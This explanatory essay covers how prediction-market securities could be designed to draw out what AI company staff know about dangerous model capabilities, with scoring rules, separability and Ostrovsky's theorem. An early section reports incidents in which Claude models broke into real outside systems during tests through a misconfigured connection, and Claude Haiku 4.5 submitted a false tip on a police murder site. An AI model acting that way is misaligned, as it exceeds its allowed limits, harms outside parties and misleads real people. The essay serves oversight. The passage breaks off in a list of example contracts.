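# Prediction-market securities designed to reveal what AI company staff know about dangerous capabilities

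## What AI company staff know and how a market turns beliefs into a price

In a prediction market, people trade claims on uncertain events, such as the result of an election, and the organiser runs the market mainly for the information in its prices. A trader who thinks a price is wrong can profit by moving it towards what they believe, so public prices can come to reflect private knowledge. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan, 2012) lists politics, business, disease surveillance and entertainment among the fields where such markets have produced forecasts at least as accurate as the alternatives.

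AI companies are an obvious place to try the idea because their staff hold much of the evidence about dangerous capabilities. These are abilities of an AI model that could contribute to severe harm, such as attacking computer systems or helping to make biological weapons. An insider is someone whose work at such a company gives them evidence the public lacks. The organiser runs the market to learn something, and might be the company's own board, a regulator or a funder. Insiders trade a security, which is a claim whose payoff depends on what turns out to be true. The organiser chooses the security.

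### What insiders learn first

Companies test their models before release, so the staff who run the tests know results that nobody outside the company has seen. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a system card (a long report on a model's test results and known risks) with each release and a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It has also started publishing standalone reports between those dates, but a result that comes in the week after a risk report can still remain unpublished for months. Staff also know which models are close to release and whether a worrying result has delayed a launch.

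Staff also have less obvious knowledge about the tests themselves. A score means little if the test was set up wrongly, and the engineer who set it up is better placed to notice than someone reading a published table. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents but missed a batch of transcripts. In August, staff came across that batch while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR, and found in it a fourth incident, from January. The audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic's August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, adds that a review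 of recent internal tests found various other misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a breach of systems outside the test environment. An engineer who had spotted the open connection in the spring would have had evidence about how far to trust every result from those exercises.

Two cases from 2026 show how long the public can wait, and for what different reasons.

On July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip saying it might have information about the case. Its instructions ruled out actions such as logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached a detective. Hutchinson (2026), in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, reports that Anthropic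 discovered the incident on September 28 and told the police on October 7, two days before it published its report. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

By those dates, 81 days passed between the tip and the call to the police, and the company says it did not know for the first 72. Trading can pass knowledge from one person to another, but it is no substitute for searching the logs. A market among the company's staff could therefore have shortened the delay by nine days at most, unless an employee had noticed earlier and kept quiet, which nothing in the reporting indicates.

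The second case looks much more like a problem a market might solve. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on December 5 that in recent months, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The public got its first hint on December 2, when US cybersecurity officials said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptographic systems in use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot tell how long staff had known. But for part of those months, a group of employees could have priced a contract on "AI finds a weakness in widely used cryptography this year" far better than anyone else.

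The companies kept quiet on purpose to give defenders time, and a price jump in the autumn would have alerted attackers too. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, a comment on a web forum, argues that markets can draw private information out of insiders and keep the public and policymakers aware of what happens inside the companies. It also concedes that some information is dangerous to leak. That danger is a reason to consider markets whose prices only a board or a regulator can see, and several proposals would place the market inside the company.

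### From a belief to a price

The simplest security is an event contract, which pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose the event is that a company's next model can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help, and an insider puts the probability at 0.80. The contract is then worth 80 cents on average to the insider. If it trades at 50 cents, the insider expects a profit of 30 cents on each contract and buys, which drives the price up. If it trades above 80 cents, the insider would rather sell, which drives the price down. The insider has no reason to trade only when the price equals their own probability.

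This argument assumes that the trader is risk-neutral, meaning that they care about the average gain and not about how much outcomes vary. Real employees have limited savings and dislike large losses, so they will often stop buying before the price reaches what they believe the security is worth. An ordinary market also needs somebody willing to take the other side of each trade, and a market of a dozen colleagues may have nobody. Because of both problems, designers have moved towards markets in which the organiser runs an automated trader that is always ready to buy and sell.

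The theory of these automated markets starts with paying a single forecaster. A scoring rule sets a payment that depends on the forecast and on what then happens. Some natural rules work badly. For example, a rule that pays forecasters, in dollars, the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.80 expects 68 cents for reporting that honestly but 80 cents for claiming the event is certain.

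A scoring rule is proper if a risk-neutral forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. The Brier rule, which penalizes a forecaster by the square of the error, is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.80 expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 0.80, 0.20 for reporting 1 and 0.25 for reporting 0.50. The logarithmic rule, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper.

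A scoring rule handles one forecaster at a time and has no means of combining several. The economist Robin Hanson's answer was the market scoring rule, which Chen and colleagues describe as a strictly proper scoring rule that traders share in sequence. The organiser posts an opening forecast. Each trader in turn may replace the current forecast with a new one, and after the event is decided receives the score of their own forecast minus the score of the forecast they replaced. Traders therefore earn money for improving the forecast and lose money for making it worse, while anyone with nothing to add can leave it alone. Someone who trades once, or who thinks only about the current trade, does best by moving the forecast all the way to their own belief. (A trader who expects to come back later may have reasons to hold off.)

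None of this needs to look like an exam. A market scoring rule has an equivalent form in which people simply buy and sell contracts at posted prices, and Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, give the formulas for the logarithmic version. Let *y* be the number of contracts traders hold that pay if the event happens and *n* the number that pay if it doesn't. The total that traders have paid in is the change, since the market opened, in

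C = *b* × ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)),

and the price of the first kind of contract is

e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)).

The number *b*, the liquidity parameter, sets how much money it takes to shift the price.

If *b* = 100 and the market is empty, the opening price is 0.50. To raise it to 0.80, the insider must buy enough contracts, *y*, that e^(*y*/100) = 4, which is about 138.6. They cost 100 × ln 5 − 100 × ln 2, or $91.63, an average of 66 cents each, because the price climbs as the insider buys. If the event happens, the contracts pay $138.63 and the insider makes a profit of $47.00. If it doesn't, the insider loses the full $91.63. The scoring formula gives the same two figures more directly: 100 × ln(0.80/0.50) = 47.00 and 100 × ln(0.20/0.50) = −91.63.

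If 0.80 is the right probability, the expected gain is 0.80 × 47.00 − 0.20 × 91.63, or $19.27. Stopping at 0.70 would lower the expected gain to $16.70. Continuing to 0.90 would lower it to $14.83, since the last contracts cost more than they are worth. The expected gain is highest when the trader moves the price to 0.80, as properness requires.

The organiser pays for the information, up to a limit. Suppose a second trader disagrees and moves the price from 0.80 back to 0.60. If the event then happens, the second trader loses $28.77 and the first gains $47.00, so the organiser pays the difference, $18.23. A single trader would have received the same amount for moving the price from 0.50 to 0.60. However many people trade, the gains and losses from intermediate price moves cancel, so for a given outcome the organiser's bill depends only on the opening and closing prices. With an opening price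 of 0.50, the most the organiser can lose is 100 × ln 2, or $69.31, which happens when the market closes near certainty and is right. With an opening price of 0.25, the organiser can lose up to $138.63 if the event happens.

These are small sums for an engineer at an AI company. They scale proportionally with *b*, so with *b* at 10,000 the same trade has an expected gain of $1,927, and the organiser risks $6,931 on a contract that opens at 0.50. The insider would also have to risk $9,163, so the dislike of large losses would matter again.

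### Who can tell what apart

The discussion so far has assumed one insider with one probability. But several people may each hold part of the answer. For example, one employee may know a test score while another knows whether the test was any good. Economists describe this case with a model of states and signals.

A state of the world is a complete description of everything relevant that is uncertain. Suppose a company has run a hacking test on a new model. The score was high or low, and the setup was sound or faulty, which makes four states. For simplicity, assume the model has the dangerous capability only if a high score came from a sound test. An evaluator has seen the score, and an engineer has checked the setup.

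| State | Score | Setup | Capability present? | States the evaluator cannot rule out | States the engineer cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Sound | Yes | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
| 2 | High | Faulty | No | 1, 2 | 2, 4 |
| 3 | Low | Sound | No | 3, 4 | 1, 3 |
| 4 | Low | Faulty | No | 3, 4 | 2, 4 |

Each trader's private signal is the set of states that trader cannot rule out. If the true state is 1, the evaluator's signal is {1, 2} and the engineer's is {1, 3}. The signal structure, shown in the last two columns, specifies which states each trader can tell apart. Chen and colleagues follow the standard model in assuming that all the traders know this structure. For example, the evaluator knows that the engineer has checked the setup, but not what the engineer found.

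The traders also start from a common prior, the probabilities they all share before they receive their signals. Here the prior is one quarter for each state. Sharing a prior is a strong assumption for people who work on AI, where colleagues looking at the same evidence often disagree about what it means, but it separates differences in information from differences in outlook.

Pooled information is what would be known if all the traders shared their signals. In state 1, the only state that both employees still think possible is state 1, so together they know for certain that the model has the capability, although each alone would give it a probability of one half. But if the capability also depended on something nobody had tested, two states would remain possible after everyone had shared their signals, and the best possible price would be between 0 and 1. The same was true of the police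 tip until September 28 because, as far as anyone has reported, there was no signal to pool.

Suppose the two employees trade an event contract on the capability under the logarithmic rule, without speaking to each other. The price opens at 0.25, the common prior. The evaluator, who has seen a high score, moves it to 0.50. The engineer infers that the score was high, because after a low score the evaluator would have sold, pushing the price towards zero. The engineer also knows that the setup was sound, and so buys until the price is close to 1. The organiser, who has seen neither the score nor the setup, can learn the answer from the price.

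The market worked because the evaluator's first trade revealed the score. With a different event, the same two people with the same knowledge can leave the price where it opened, even though together they know the answer. A perfectly priced contract may also pay out on something other than what the organiser wants to know. Which securities make prices reveal the traders' pooled information about an event the organiser cares about?

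## When a price absorbs everything the traders know

The evaluator and the engineer succeeded because a low score was enough to rule the capability out. Now suppose that a bad test can err in either direction. A model may score high because the answers leaked into its training data, or low because a broken tool kept it from showing what it can do. To keep the case simple, say that a sound test always points the right way and a misleading test always points the wrong way. The model is then dangerous if the score is high and the test sound, or if the score is low and the test misleading. A contract that pays $1 if the model is dangerous has these payoffs:

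| | Test sound | Test misleading |
|---|---|---|
| **High score** | $1 | $0 |
| **Low score** | $0 | $1 |

The evaluator knows the row (the score) and the engineer knows the column (whether the test is sound). All four states are equally likely at the start, so the price opens at 50 cents. Whatever the score, the evaluator thinks the test is as likely to be misleading as sound, and so values the contract at 50 cents. The engineer, who doesn't know the score, also values it at 50 cents. Neither expects to make money by moving the price, so it stays at 50 cents. Each would have done the same with the opposite information, so neither learns anything from the other's inaction, even though their combined information would show whether the model is dangerous.

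Chen and colleagues give an election example of the same problem. A political analyst in Washington knows whether winning the Iowa caucus will secure or ruin a candidate's chances, and a local caucus-goer knows who will win Iowa, yet the contract on the candidate stays at 50 cents. They adapted the example from Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982). *We Can't Disagree Forever* studies two people who take turns announcing their probability for an event. If they have a common prior, they always end up agreeing, but the probability they agree on may differ from the one they would have reached by showing each other their evidence.

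### Aggregation and separability

Let *X* be the security, ω* the true state and Π(ω*) the traders' pooled information in that state. Chen and colleagues say that the traders aggregate their information if successive prices converge in probability to E[*X* | Π(ω*)], the security's expected value given the pooled information. That is, as trading continues, the probability that the price differs from that value by more than any fixed amount goes to zero. The evaluator and the engineer together know the answer, so if they aggregated their information, the price would converge to $1 or $0.

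Traders fail to aggregate when they get stuck on a wrong number that none of them has a reason to dispute. Write Πᵢ(ω) for the private signal that trader *i* receives in state ω. A security is non-separable if some probability distribution *P* over the states and some number *v* meet two conditions. For every trader *i* and every state ω with *P*(ω) > 0,

E[*X* | Πᵢ(ω)] = Σ *P*(ω′)*X*(ω′) / Σ *P*(ω′) = *v*,

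where both sums run over the states ω′ in Πᵢ(ω). In words, every trader values the security at *v*, whatever signal they received. The other condition is that *v* differs from E[*X* | Π(ω)] in at least one state with *P*(ω) > 0, so that the consensus is sometimes wrong. If no such *P* and *v* exist, the security is separable, and traders can all agree on its value only when that value reflects their pooled information.

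The danger contract is non-separable because a probability of one quarter for each state and *v* = 0.50 meet both conditions. Other numbers meet them too. Suppose high scores usually come from sound tests and low scores from misleading ones, so that the two dangerous states have a probability of 0.40 each and the two safe states 0.10 each. The evaluator and the engineer then both value the contract at 80 cents, whatever they have seen, and the price stays there even when the model is safe. An organiser might well conclude from that price that staff have found strong evidence of danger, although it reflects only the probabilities the traders started with.

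### How special the failure is

The stalemate depends on exact probabilities. Suppose half of all scores are high, as before, but the test is sound with probability 0.6 whatever the score. The evaluator then values the contract at 60 cents after a high score and 40 cents after a low one. Either trade reveals the score to the engineer, who then moves the price to $1 or $0. If the engineer goes first, the price doesn't move on that turn, because the engineer considers high and low scores equally likely. The engineer then moves it to $1 or $0 on their second turn, after the evaluator has traded.

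Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for almost every prior, two people who announce their probabilities to each other reach the answer they would have reached by sharing their evidence. One could fairly conclude that the stalemate is a curiosity.

In practice it is less rare than that, because the reward for breaking it can be tiny. With the liquidity parameter *b* at 100, the evaluator expects to gain $2.01 by moving the price from 0.50 to 0.60. If the test is sound with probability 0.51, the expected gain is only 2 cents. In theory a trader would still trade for the 2 cents and so reveal the score, but an employee with other work to do probably won't bother. The rewards are also uneven. When the probability is 0.6, the engineer, who trades last, expects to gain $67.30, which might tempt the evaluator to wait and try to go last instead.

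### Ostrovsky's theorem

In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, Michael Ostrovsky (2012) proved that separable securities always aggregate traders' information, while non-separable securities may not. The traders in his model are strategic, so they think ahead and may bluff or hold back. They take turns changing the price under a market scoring rule, with infinitely many turns before the market closes. If the security is separable, the price converges to the value implied by the traders' pooled information for every common prior, every opening price and every Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no trader can gain by changing only their own). If the security is non-separable, the price fails to converge to that value in at least one equilibrium for at least one prior. Ostrovsky proved the same result for a model of an ordinary financial market, where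 dealers set prices and some people trade for reasons unrelated to information.

The result for non-separable securities is easy to prove. Take the *P* and *v* from the definition and let *P* be the prior. Everyone values the security at *v*, so leaving the price at *v* forever is an equilibrium.

For separable securities, imagine an outsider who shares the prior, knows the traders' strategies and watches the prices, but has no private signal. After each trade, the outsider revises the probability of each state. These probabilities form a martingale, meaning that the best forecast of each one's future value is its current value. Because they also stay between 0 and 1, they must converge. If they converge while two states with different payoffs still look possible, separability implies that the traders cannot all value the security at the same number under every signal they might receive,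 so at least one of them will sometimes have a better estimate than the market price. Ostrovsky shows that this trader can expect to earn more than some fixed positive amount from a single trade, whatever the current price.

The outsider's beliefs have settled, so the opportunity keeps coming back without shrinking. But a trader's total expected profit is finite, so the expected profit still to come must shrink towards zero. Eventually the trader would gain more by taking the opportunity than by following the planned strategy, which contradicts the assumption that the strategies are an equilibrium. The outsider must therefore end up certain of the security's value, and that value must be the true one, since the outsider's beliefs are right on average. If the price then stayed at any other value, even the outsider could profit by correcting it.

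Myopic traders, who consider only the trade they are making, are a simpler case. They move the price to their current belief at every turn, like the two people announcing probabilities. Chen and colleagues proved that such traders always aggregate their information in a finite number of rounds if and only if the securities are separable. Their proof, like their extension of Ostrovsky's theorem, covers markets with several securities.

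For separable securities, the theorem describes what happens in every equilibrium, but when Ostrovsky wrote, it was not known whether an equilibrium always exists under an ordinary market scoring rule. The theorem also doesn't establish how quickly the price absorbs the traders' information, and a price that has stopped moving may not yet have absorbed all of it. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) construct a conversation in which two perfectly rational people each announce a probability of 1/4 twice and then jump to 3/4. The first 1/4 reveals nothing, but each repetition rules out states in which the speaker would have been certain, until one of the two people has a reason to change their mind.

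For non-separable securities, the theorem shows only that aggregation can fail under some priors. Ostrovsky adds that under a market scoring rule, traders with a typical prior still aggregate their information if they never randomise. Whether they do so when they randomise is an open question. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) explains that the danger is that traders can start from a harmless prior and update to beliefs at which they get stuck.

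The price could get stuck at 50 cents even when the test is sound with probability 0.6. Suppose the engineer trades first and, on finding a sound test, behaves two times in three exactly as if it were misleading. An evaluator who sees that behaviour will think the test equally likely to be sound or misleading, so the price returns to 50 cents and neither trader is willing to move it. The theorem does not rule this out, although it is unclear why an engineer who wanted to make money would behave this way.

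### Contracts that pass the test

A security that pays in only one state is separable whenever the traders' pooled information identifies the true state. The previous section's contract, which paid only after a high score on a sound test, is an example. The price of such a security cannot settle at a wrong value. Suppose all the traders value it at the same number above zero. Then none of them has ruled out the paying state, since a trader who had would value the security at zero. If any other state were the true one, at least one trader would have ruled out the paying state. The paying state is therefore the true one, and the consensus price is $1. This argument fails for the danger contract because that contract pays in two states.

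Additive securities, whose value is a sum of numbers that each depend on one trader's signal, are also separable. For instance, if ten employees each know the result of one hacking test, a security that pays $1 for every test the model passed is additive. Suppose again that all ten expect the same value whatever their signals. The security's value is then uncorrelated with each of the ten results. Since it is the sum of those results, it is uncorrelated with itself, which is possible only if it doesn't vary.

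Ostrovsky shows that the same holds for any security whose value never falls as such a sum rises. A contract that pays $1 if the model passed at least seven of the ten tests is therefore separable. A contract on whether the number of passes is odd is not separable, for the same reason as the danger contract: nine results give no information about the answer without the tenth.

These results depend on what each trader knows. If someone who had both seen the score and checked the test joined the market, the danger contract would become separable, because that person would disagree with any wrong price. The organiser could also add a second contract on the score alone, which would let the evaluator reveal it.

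### The assumptions about traders

**A common prior.** The theorem assumes that traders start with the same probabilities, so it doesn't cover colleagues who read the same evidence differently. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (Galanis, 2025) gives an example with the same structure as the danger contract. Suppose the evaluator initially gives each dangerous state a probability of 1/6 and each safe one 1/3, while the engineer does the reverse. The evaluator then values the contract at 33 cents whatever the score, and the engineer values it at 67 cents whatever the state of the test. Under a market scoring rule, they would push the price back and forth between those values, each expecting to profit from every move, and neither would learn anything.

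Some theorists reply that rational people should not have different priors. Hanson (2006) argues that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Stephen Morris asks why economists accept personal tastes but are so unwilling to accept personal probabilities. Hanson's argument concerns ideal reasoners, so it is little help to an organiser whose staff disagree.

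A better reply is to replace the common prior with a track record. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) studies two parties who exchange predictions on a long series of questions. It assumes only that each party is calibrated whatever the other has just predicted, which means roughly that events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The two parties then come close to agreeing on most questions.

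However, traders can agree on a prediction that doesn't reflect everything they know between them. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows that agreement does combine their evidence under an added condition. Whenever the pooled evidence allows a better prediction than a constant guess, one party's evidence alone must allow a prediction at least slightly better than that guess. The evaluator and the engineer don't meet this condition when all four states are equally likely. It also takes many settled questions to establish calibration, and staff could build up a record on weekly test scores but hardly on rare and severe harms.

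**A known signal structure.** The engineer can interpret the evaluator's trade only by knowing that the evaluator has seen the score. In a company with thousands of staff, a jump from 50 to 60 cents might come from a test result, a rumour or a trader who likes to gamble. The standard reply is to define the states in more detail, so that each one also specifies who has seen what. The signal structure is then common knowledge by construction. This is logically sound, but a contract that used to pay in one state may now pay in several, so the organiser has to check again that it is separable.

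Traders would also have far more to work out, and they may fail. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) ran markets with teams of three AI agents, who traded separable securities and knew the full signal structure. In the two easiest set-ups, the median price of the correct outcome was almost $1. In the hardest, which required more than two steps of reasoning about what others knew, it was 50 cents. Stronger models, tested in April 2026, did better in the easier set-ups but not in the hardest. Most people in comparable experiments also manage no more than two steps.

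**Risk neutrality.** Cautious traders stop before the price reaches their belief, so the final price may be a compromise. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) analyses cautious traders who hold different beliefs and don't learn from one another. With one common way of modelling caution, the price converges to the normalised geometric mean of their beliefs. With equal weights, for example, beliefs of 0.80 and 0.50 give a price of about 0.67, even if the evidence behind them would together justify near certainty.

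But a cautious trader who does learn from prices can still pass information on. Someone who thinks the price is too low will usually buy a little, and others can learn from a small purchase as well as from a large one. Ostrovsky cites a proof by Iyer, Johari and Moallemi that risk-averse traders also aggregate their information, though under a stronger condition than separability. Dislike of vague odds, as opposed to risk, is a more serious problem. *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity* (Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis, 2024) shows that it can prevent separable securities from aggregating traders' information.

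**Unlimited rounds.** Real markets close, and a warning about a model is most useful before its release. Collina and colleagues show that two calibrated parties who state their beliefs honestly come within ε of each other on all but a fraction δ of questions after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, however complicated the evidence. Coming within 5 percentage points on 90% of questions could therefore take up to 4,000 rounds, far too many for a busy engineer. That is the worst case, though, and small examples finish far sooner. In all four of Galanis's set-ups, myopic traders who reasoned perfectly would reach the truth after one trade each.

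There is no such limit for strategic traders. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) describes Ostrovsky's theorem as showing that they aggregate their information "eventually", and how long they withhold it depends on how their pieces of information relate to each other.

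## Securities that tell the organiser about the event it cares about

A security that pays $1 whatever happens is separable, because every trader values it at $1 and they can never agree on a wrong price. But the organiser learns nothing from that price, which it knew before anyone traded. Chen and colleagues use this example to show that an organiser needs more than aggregation. Ruberry (2013), in *Prediction Markets*, gives the less extreme example of a market that is meant to forecast the price of corn but offers contracts only on the weather. Traders may price the weather contracts perfectly, but the price of corn also depends on demand and new growing techniques, for which the market offers no contracts.

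An AI company could easily make the same mistake with test scores. Suppose the test in the evaluator and engineer example may mislead in either direction. A contract that pays $1 if the score was high is separable, because the evaluator knows its exact value and would correct any other price, so it will soon trade at $1 or $0. But if the test is as likely to be misleading as sound, an organiser who sees a price of $1 should still think the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous.

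### Distinguishing and informative securities

What the score contract lacks is a fixed link between its price and the probability of danger. Chen and colleagues define that link as follows. Consider all the beliefs that traders could hold after pooling their information, which are the probability distributions that put all their weight on states the traders cannot tell apart even together. A set of securities *X* distinguishes an event *E* if, for any two such beliefs *P* and *P*′,

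E_P[*X*] = E_P′[*X*] implies *P*(*E*) = *P*′(*E*).

Any two beliefs that lead to the same correct prices must also give the event the same probability. The organiser could then draw up a table in advance that converts each possible set of correct prices into a probability for the event.

The danger contract is trivially distinguishing because its correct price is the probability of danger, but the traders may never reach that price. With the score contract, the traders reach the correct price, but the organiser can't always work out the probability of danger from it. A set of securities is informative about an event if it is both separable, so that the traders reach the correct prices, and distinguishing, so that the organiser can work out the event's probability from those prices. The organiser then needs only the final prices. With a non-separable security, it might also need to know the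 traders' prior and their strategies to interpret what it saw.

A market can be useful without meeting the demanding standard of informativeness. If tests are known to be sound nine times in ten, a score contract at $1 implies a 90% chance that the model is dangerous, which is useful to know even though the engineer could have settled the question. Ruberry points out that real markets seem to forecast well although nobody designs them to be informative in this sense. The thesis suggests that traders may share much of their information outside the market, or that prices may reveal much, but not all, of what traders know. There is no theory yet of how much a partly informative market reveals.

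### Adding a contract on the test score

The organiser can make the danger contract informative by also offering the score contract. Suppose the score was high, the test was sound, and both contracts open at 50 cents. The evaluator still has no reason to trade the danger contract, but buys the score contract until its price is close to $1. The engineer infers from that price that the score was high. Because the engineer already knows the test was sound, they can work out that the danger contract is worth $1, and they buy it until its price reaches that value. If the test had been misleading, the engineer would have sold the danger contract until its price fell to zero.

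The pair is separable because the traders cannot all agree on a wrong price. Suppose they agree on both prices whatever signals they might have received. The evaluator always values the score contract at exactly $1 or $0, so they can all agree only if just one score is possible. The engineer, who knows the state of the test, then also knows the score and values the danger contract correctly, so the agreed prices are both correct.

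| Contracts on offer | Separable? | Distinguishes danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $1 whatever happens | Yes | No |
| Pays $1 if the score was high | Yes | No |
| Pays $1 if the model is dangerous | No | Yes |
| The score and danger contracts together | Yes | Yes |

The score contract also increases the evaluator's pay. Under the logarithmic rule with *b* at 100, moving its price from 50 cents to almost $1 earns the evaluator nearly $69.31. The score contract therefore helps even in the near-stalemates where the danger contract alone would in theory have worked but would have paid the evaluator almost nothing. Adding the score contract doubles the most the organiser can lose, from $69.31 to $138.63.

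The score contract is the evaluator's only way to pass on what they know, but an organiser that cares only about danger might leave it out as a distraction. Chen and colleagues conclude more generally that organisers may have to let people trade on facts that don't directly interest the organisers. At an AI company, those facts might include whether a tool broke during a test, whether the answers had leaked into the training data, or which version of the model the testers used.

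A contract on whether the test was sound would work as well as the score contract. The engineer would trade first, and the evaluator would then price the danger contract. So the organiser can choose whichever contract is easier to settle, and it is probably easier to check a score in the company's records than to judge whether a test was sound.

The organiser could drop the danger contract and offer only the other two. If the score and soundness contracts both end at $1, or both at $0, the model is dangerous, and otherwise it is safe. This works only because the two employees together know the state for certain. If nobody had seen the score or checked the test, both contracts might trade at 50 cents. Those prices would be correct if high scores always came from sound tests and low scores from misleading ones, in which case the model would certainly be dangerous. They would also be correct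 if high scores always came from misleading tests and low scores from sound ones, in which case it would certainly be safe. The two prices don't show how the score and the test's soundness are related, so keeping the danger contract is safer.

### Two contracts that fail separately and succeed together

The score contract was separable by itself, but a market doesn't need such a contract. Chen and colleagues show this with a six-state example. Their states are numbered, but the example fits a story about a release exactly.

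A company is about to release either model A or model B. A manager knows which one, but not what it can do. A tester has tested both but doesn't know which one the company chose. There are three possible sets of test results, and the table shows the dangerous capability of the released model in each case.

| Tester's results | If the company releases A | If the company releases B |
|---|---|---|
| First | Hacking | Biological weapons |
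| Second | Neither | Hacking |
| Third | Biological weapons | Neither |

The organiser offers one contract that pays $1 if the released model can hack and another that pays $1 if it can help make biological weapons.

The price of the biological contract alone can get stuck at 50 cents. Suppose everyone has ruled out the second row, and the other four states are equally likely. A manager who knows that the company will release A thinks the model is equally likely to have the hacking or the biological capability, and so values the contract at 50 cents. A manager who knows that the release will be B thinks the model is equally likely to have the biological capability or neither, and gives the same value. A tester who knows which remaining row is true also values the contract at 50 cents, because it would pay under one release and not the other. Since everyone agrees, the price doesn't move.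 The hacking contract gets stuck in the same way if everyone has instead ruled out the third row.

If the organiser offers both contracts under the first of those priors, the hacking contract opens at 25 cents and the biological one at 50. If the company is going to release B, the manager knows that hacking is impossible, because B can hack only in the second row, and sells the hacking contract down to zero. The tester infers that the release is B and, having seen the first set of results, moves the biological contract to $1. Without the hacking contract, the tester would not have learned which model the company had chosen.

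The same thing happens under any prior. A tester who is unsure which model will be released gives both contracts some value after the first set of results, only the hacking contract after the second, and only the biological contract after the third. These valuations all differ from each other and from those of a tester who is sure. A consensus can therefore include an unsure tester only if a single set of results is possible. But then the manager, who knows which model will be released, also knows the results and would correct any wrong price. If the tester is never unsure, the tester's valuations are right.

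Separability is therefore a property of the whole set of contracts. An organiser who tested each contract on its own would have rejected both of these.

### One security that reveals everything

If the organiser knows the signal structure, it can in principle use a single security instead of a collection of contracts. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever the traders' pooled information identifies the true state, there is one security that is informative about every event. They construct it by assigning a different power of ten to each signal that any trader might receive. The security pays the sum of the powers assigned to the signals the traders did receive.

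For the evaluator and the engineer, let a high score be worth $1, a low score $10, a sound test $100 and a misleading test $1,000. The payoffs are then:

| | Test sound | Test misleading |
|---|---|---|
| **High score** | $101 | $1,001 |
| **Low score** | $110 | $1,010 |

The security is separable because it is additive, and distinguishing because it pays a different amount in each state. Each code occupies its own decimal place, so the organiser can work out the signals from the digits. For example, $110 has ones in the tens and hundreds places, which means a low score on a sound test.

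If the four states are equally likely, the price opens at the average of their payoffs, $555.50. An evaluator who has seen a high score moves it to $551, halfway between $101 and $1,001. The engineer recognises the high score from that price, knows that the test was sound, and moves the price to $101. The organiser looks up $101 in the table and learns that the model is dangerous.

Ruberry doubts that real traders could work with such a security, and the example shows why. The price does not rise with the danger, since the model is dangerous at $101, safe at $110 and $1,001, and dangerous again at $1,010. Small errors also matter much more than in an event contract, where prices of 95 and 99 cents lead to much the same decision. If a cautious trader stops at $105, the organiser cannot tell whether the price would have reached $101 or $110.

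The rewards are also unequal. Under the Brier rule, the expected gain from correcting a price is proportional to the square of the price change. The evaluator moves the price by $4.50 and the engineer moves it by $450, so the engineer's expected gain is 10,000 times as large. If the organiser scales the rule so that the engineer expects to earn $100, the evaluator expects to earn one cent.

This last problem comes from using powers of ten, which simplify the proof but are not essential. Any codes work if their sums are all different. If a high score adds $0, a low score $1, a sound test $0 and a misleading test $2, the security pays $0, $1, $2 or $3 depending on the state, and the engineer earns only four times as much as the evaluator. But a payout of $0 or $3 now means the model is dangerous, while $1 or $2 means it is safe, which would make the security hard for anyone to trade.

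The recipe also depends on the organiser being right about who knows what. Suppose the engineer never checked the test, and the security trades at $200. That price is correct if the score was high and the test has an 11% chance of being misleading, which makes the probability of danger 89%. It is also correct if the score was low and the test has a 10% chance of being misleading, which makes the probability of danger 10%. The organiser could not tell from the price alone which case it was in, but it could work this out if it also knew the traders' prior.

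Chen and colleagues have a remedy that works if the organiser knows in advance that the traders' knowledge is incomplete. The organiser writes codes only for what the traders can find out, which here is the score, and then uses the prior to calculate the probability of danger given that score. If it doesn't know the prior, it can pay any one trader under a scoring rule to report that probability.

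### Choosing from a list of natural contracts

Most organisers will prefer contracts that their staff can understand. An organiser might list candidates, such as "the score was above 80%" or "the test tool worked", and look for the smallest informative set. A small set is cheaper to subsidise and easier for traders, because the guarantee of aggregation assumes that they watch every price.

Chen and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set is NP-hard, even if every candidate is an event contract and the organiser knows the full signal structure. An NP-hard problem is at least as difficult as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves all cases of such a problem in time that grows only polynomially with their size, and most computer scientists suspect that none exists.

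The proof relies on a link to a puzzle called set cover. The puzzle starts with a list of groups of items, and the goal is to find the fewest groups that together include every item.

One way to see the link is to suppose that a model has at most one of six dangerous capabilities, numbered 1 to 6, and that the organiser wants to know whether it has any. A single tester knows the whole truth. Ostrovsky observes that every security is separable when the only trader is fully informed, so the organiser needs to worry only about whether its contracts are distinguishing. The obvious contract, on whether the model has any of the six capabilities, is not on the list, perhaps because nobody could settle it. The list has three contracts:

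- Contract A pays $1 if the model has capability 1, 2 or 3.
- Contract B pays $1 if it has capability 4, 5 or 6.
- Contract C pays $1 if it has capability 1, 2, 4 or 5.

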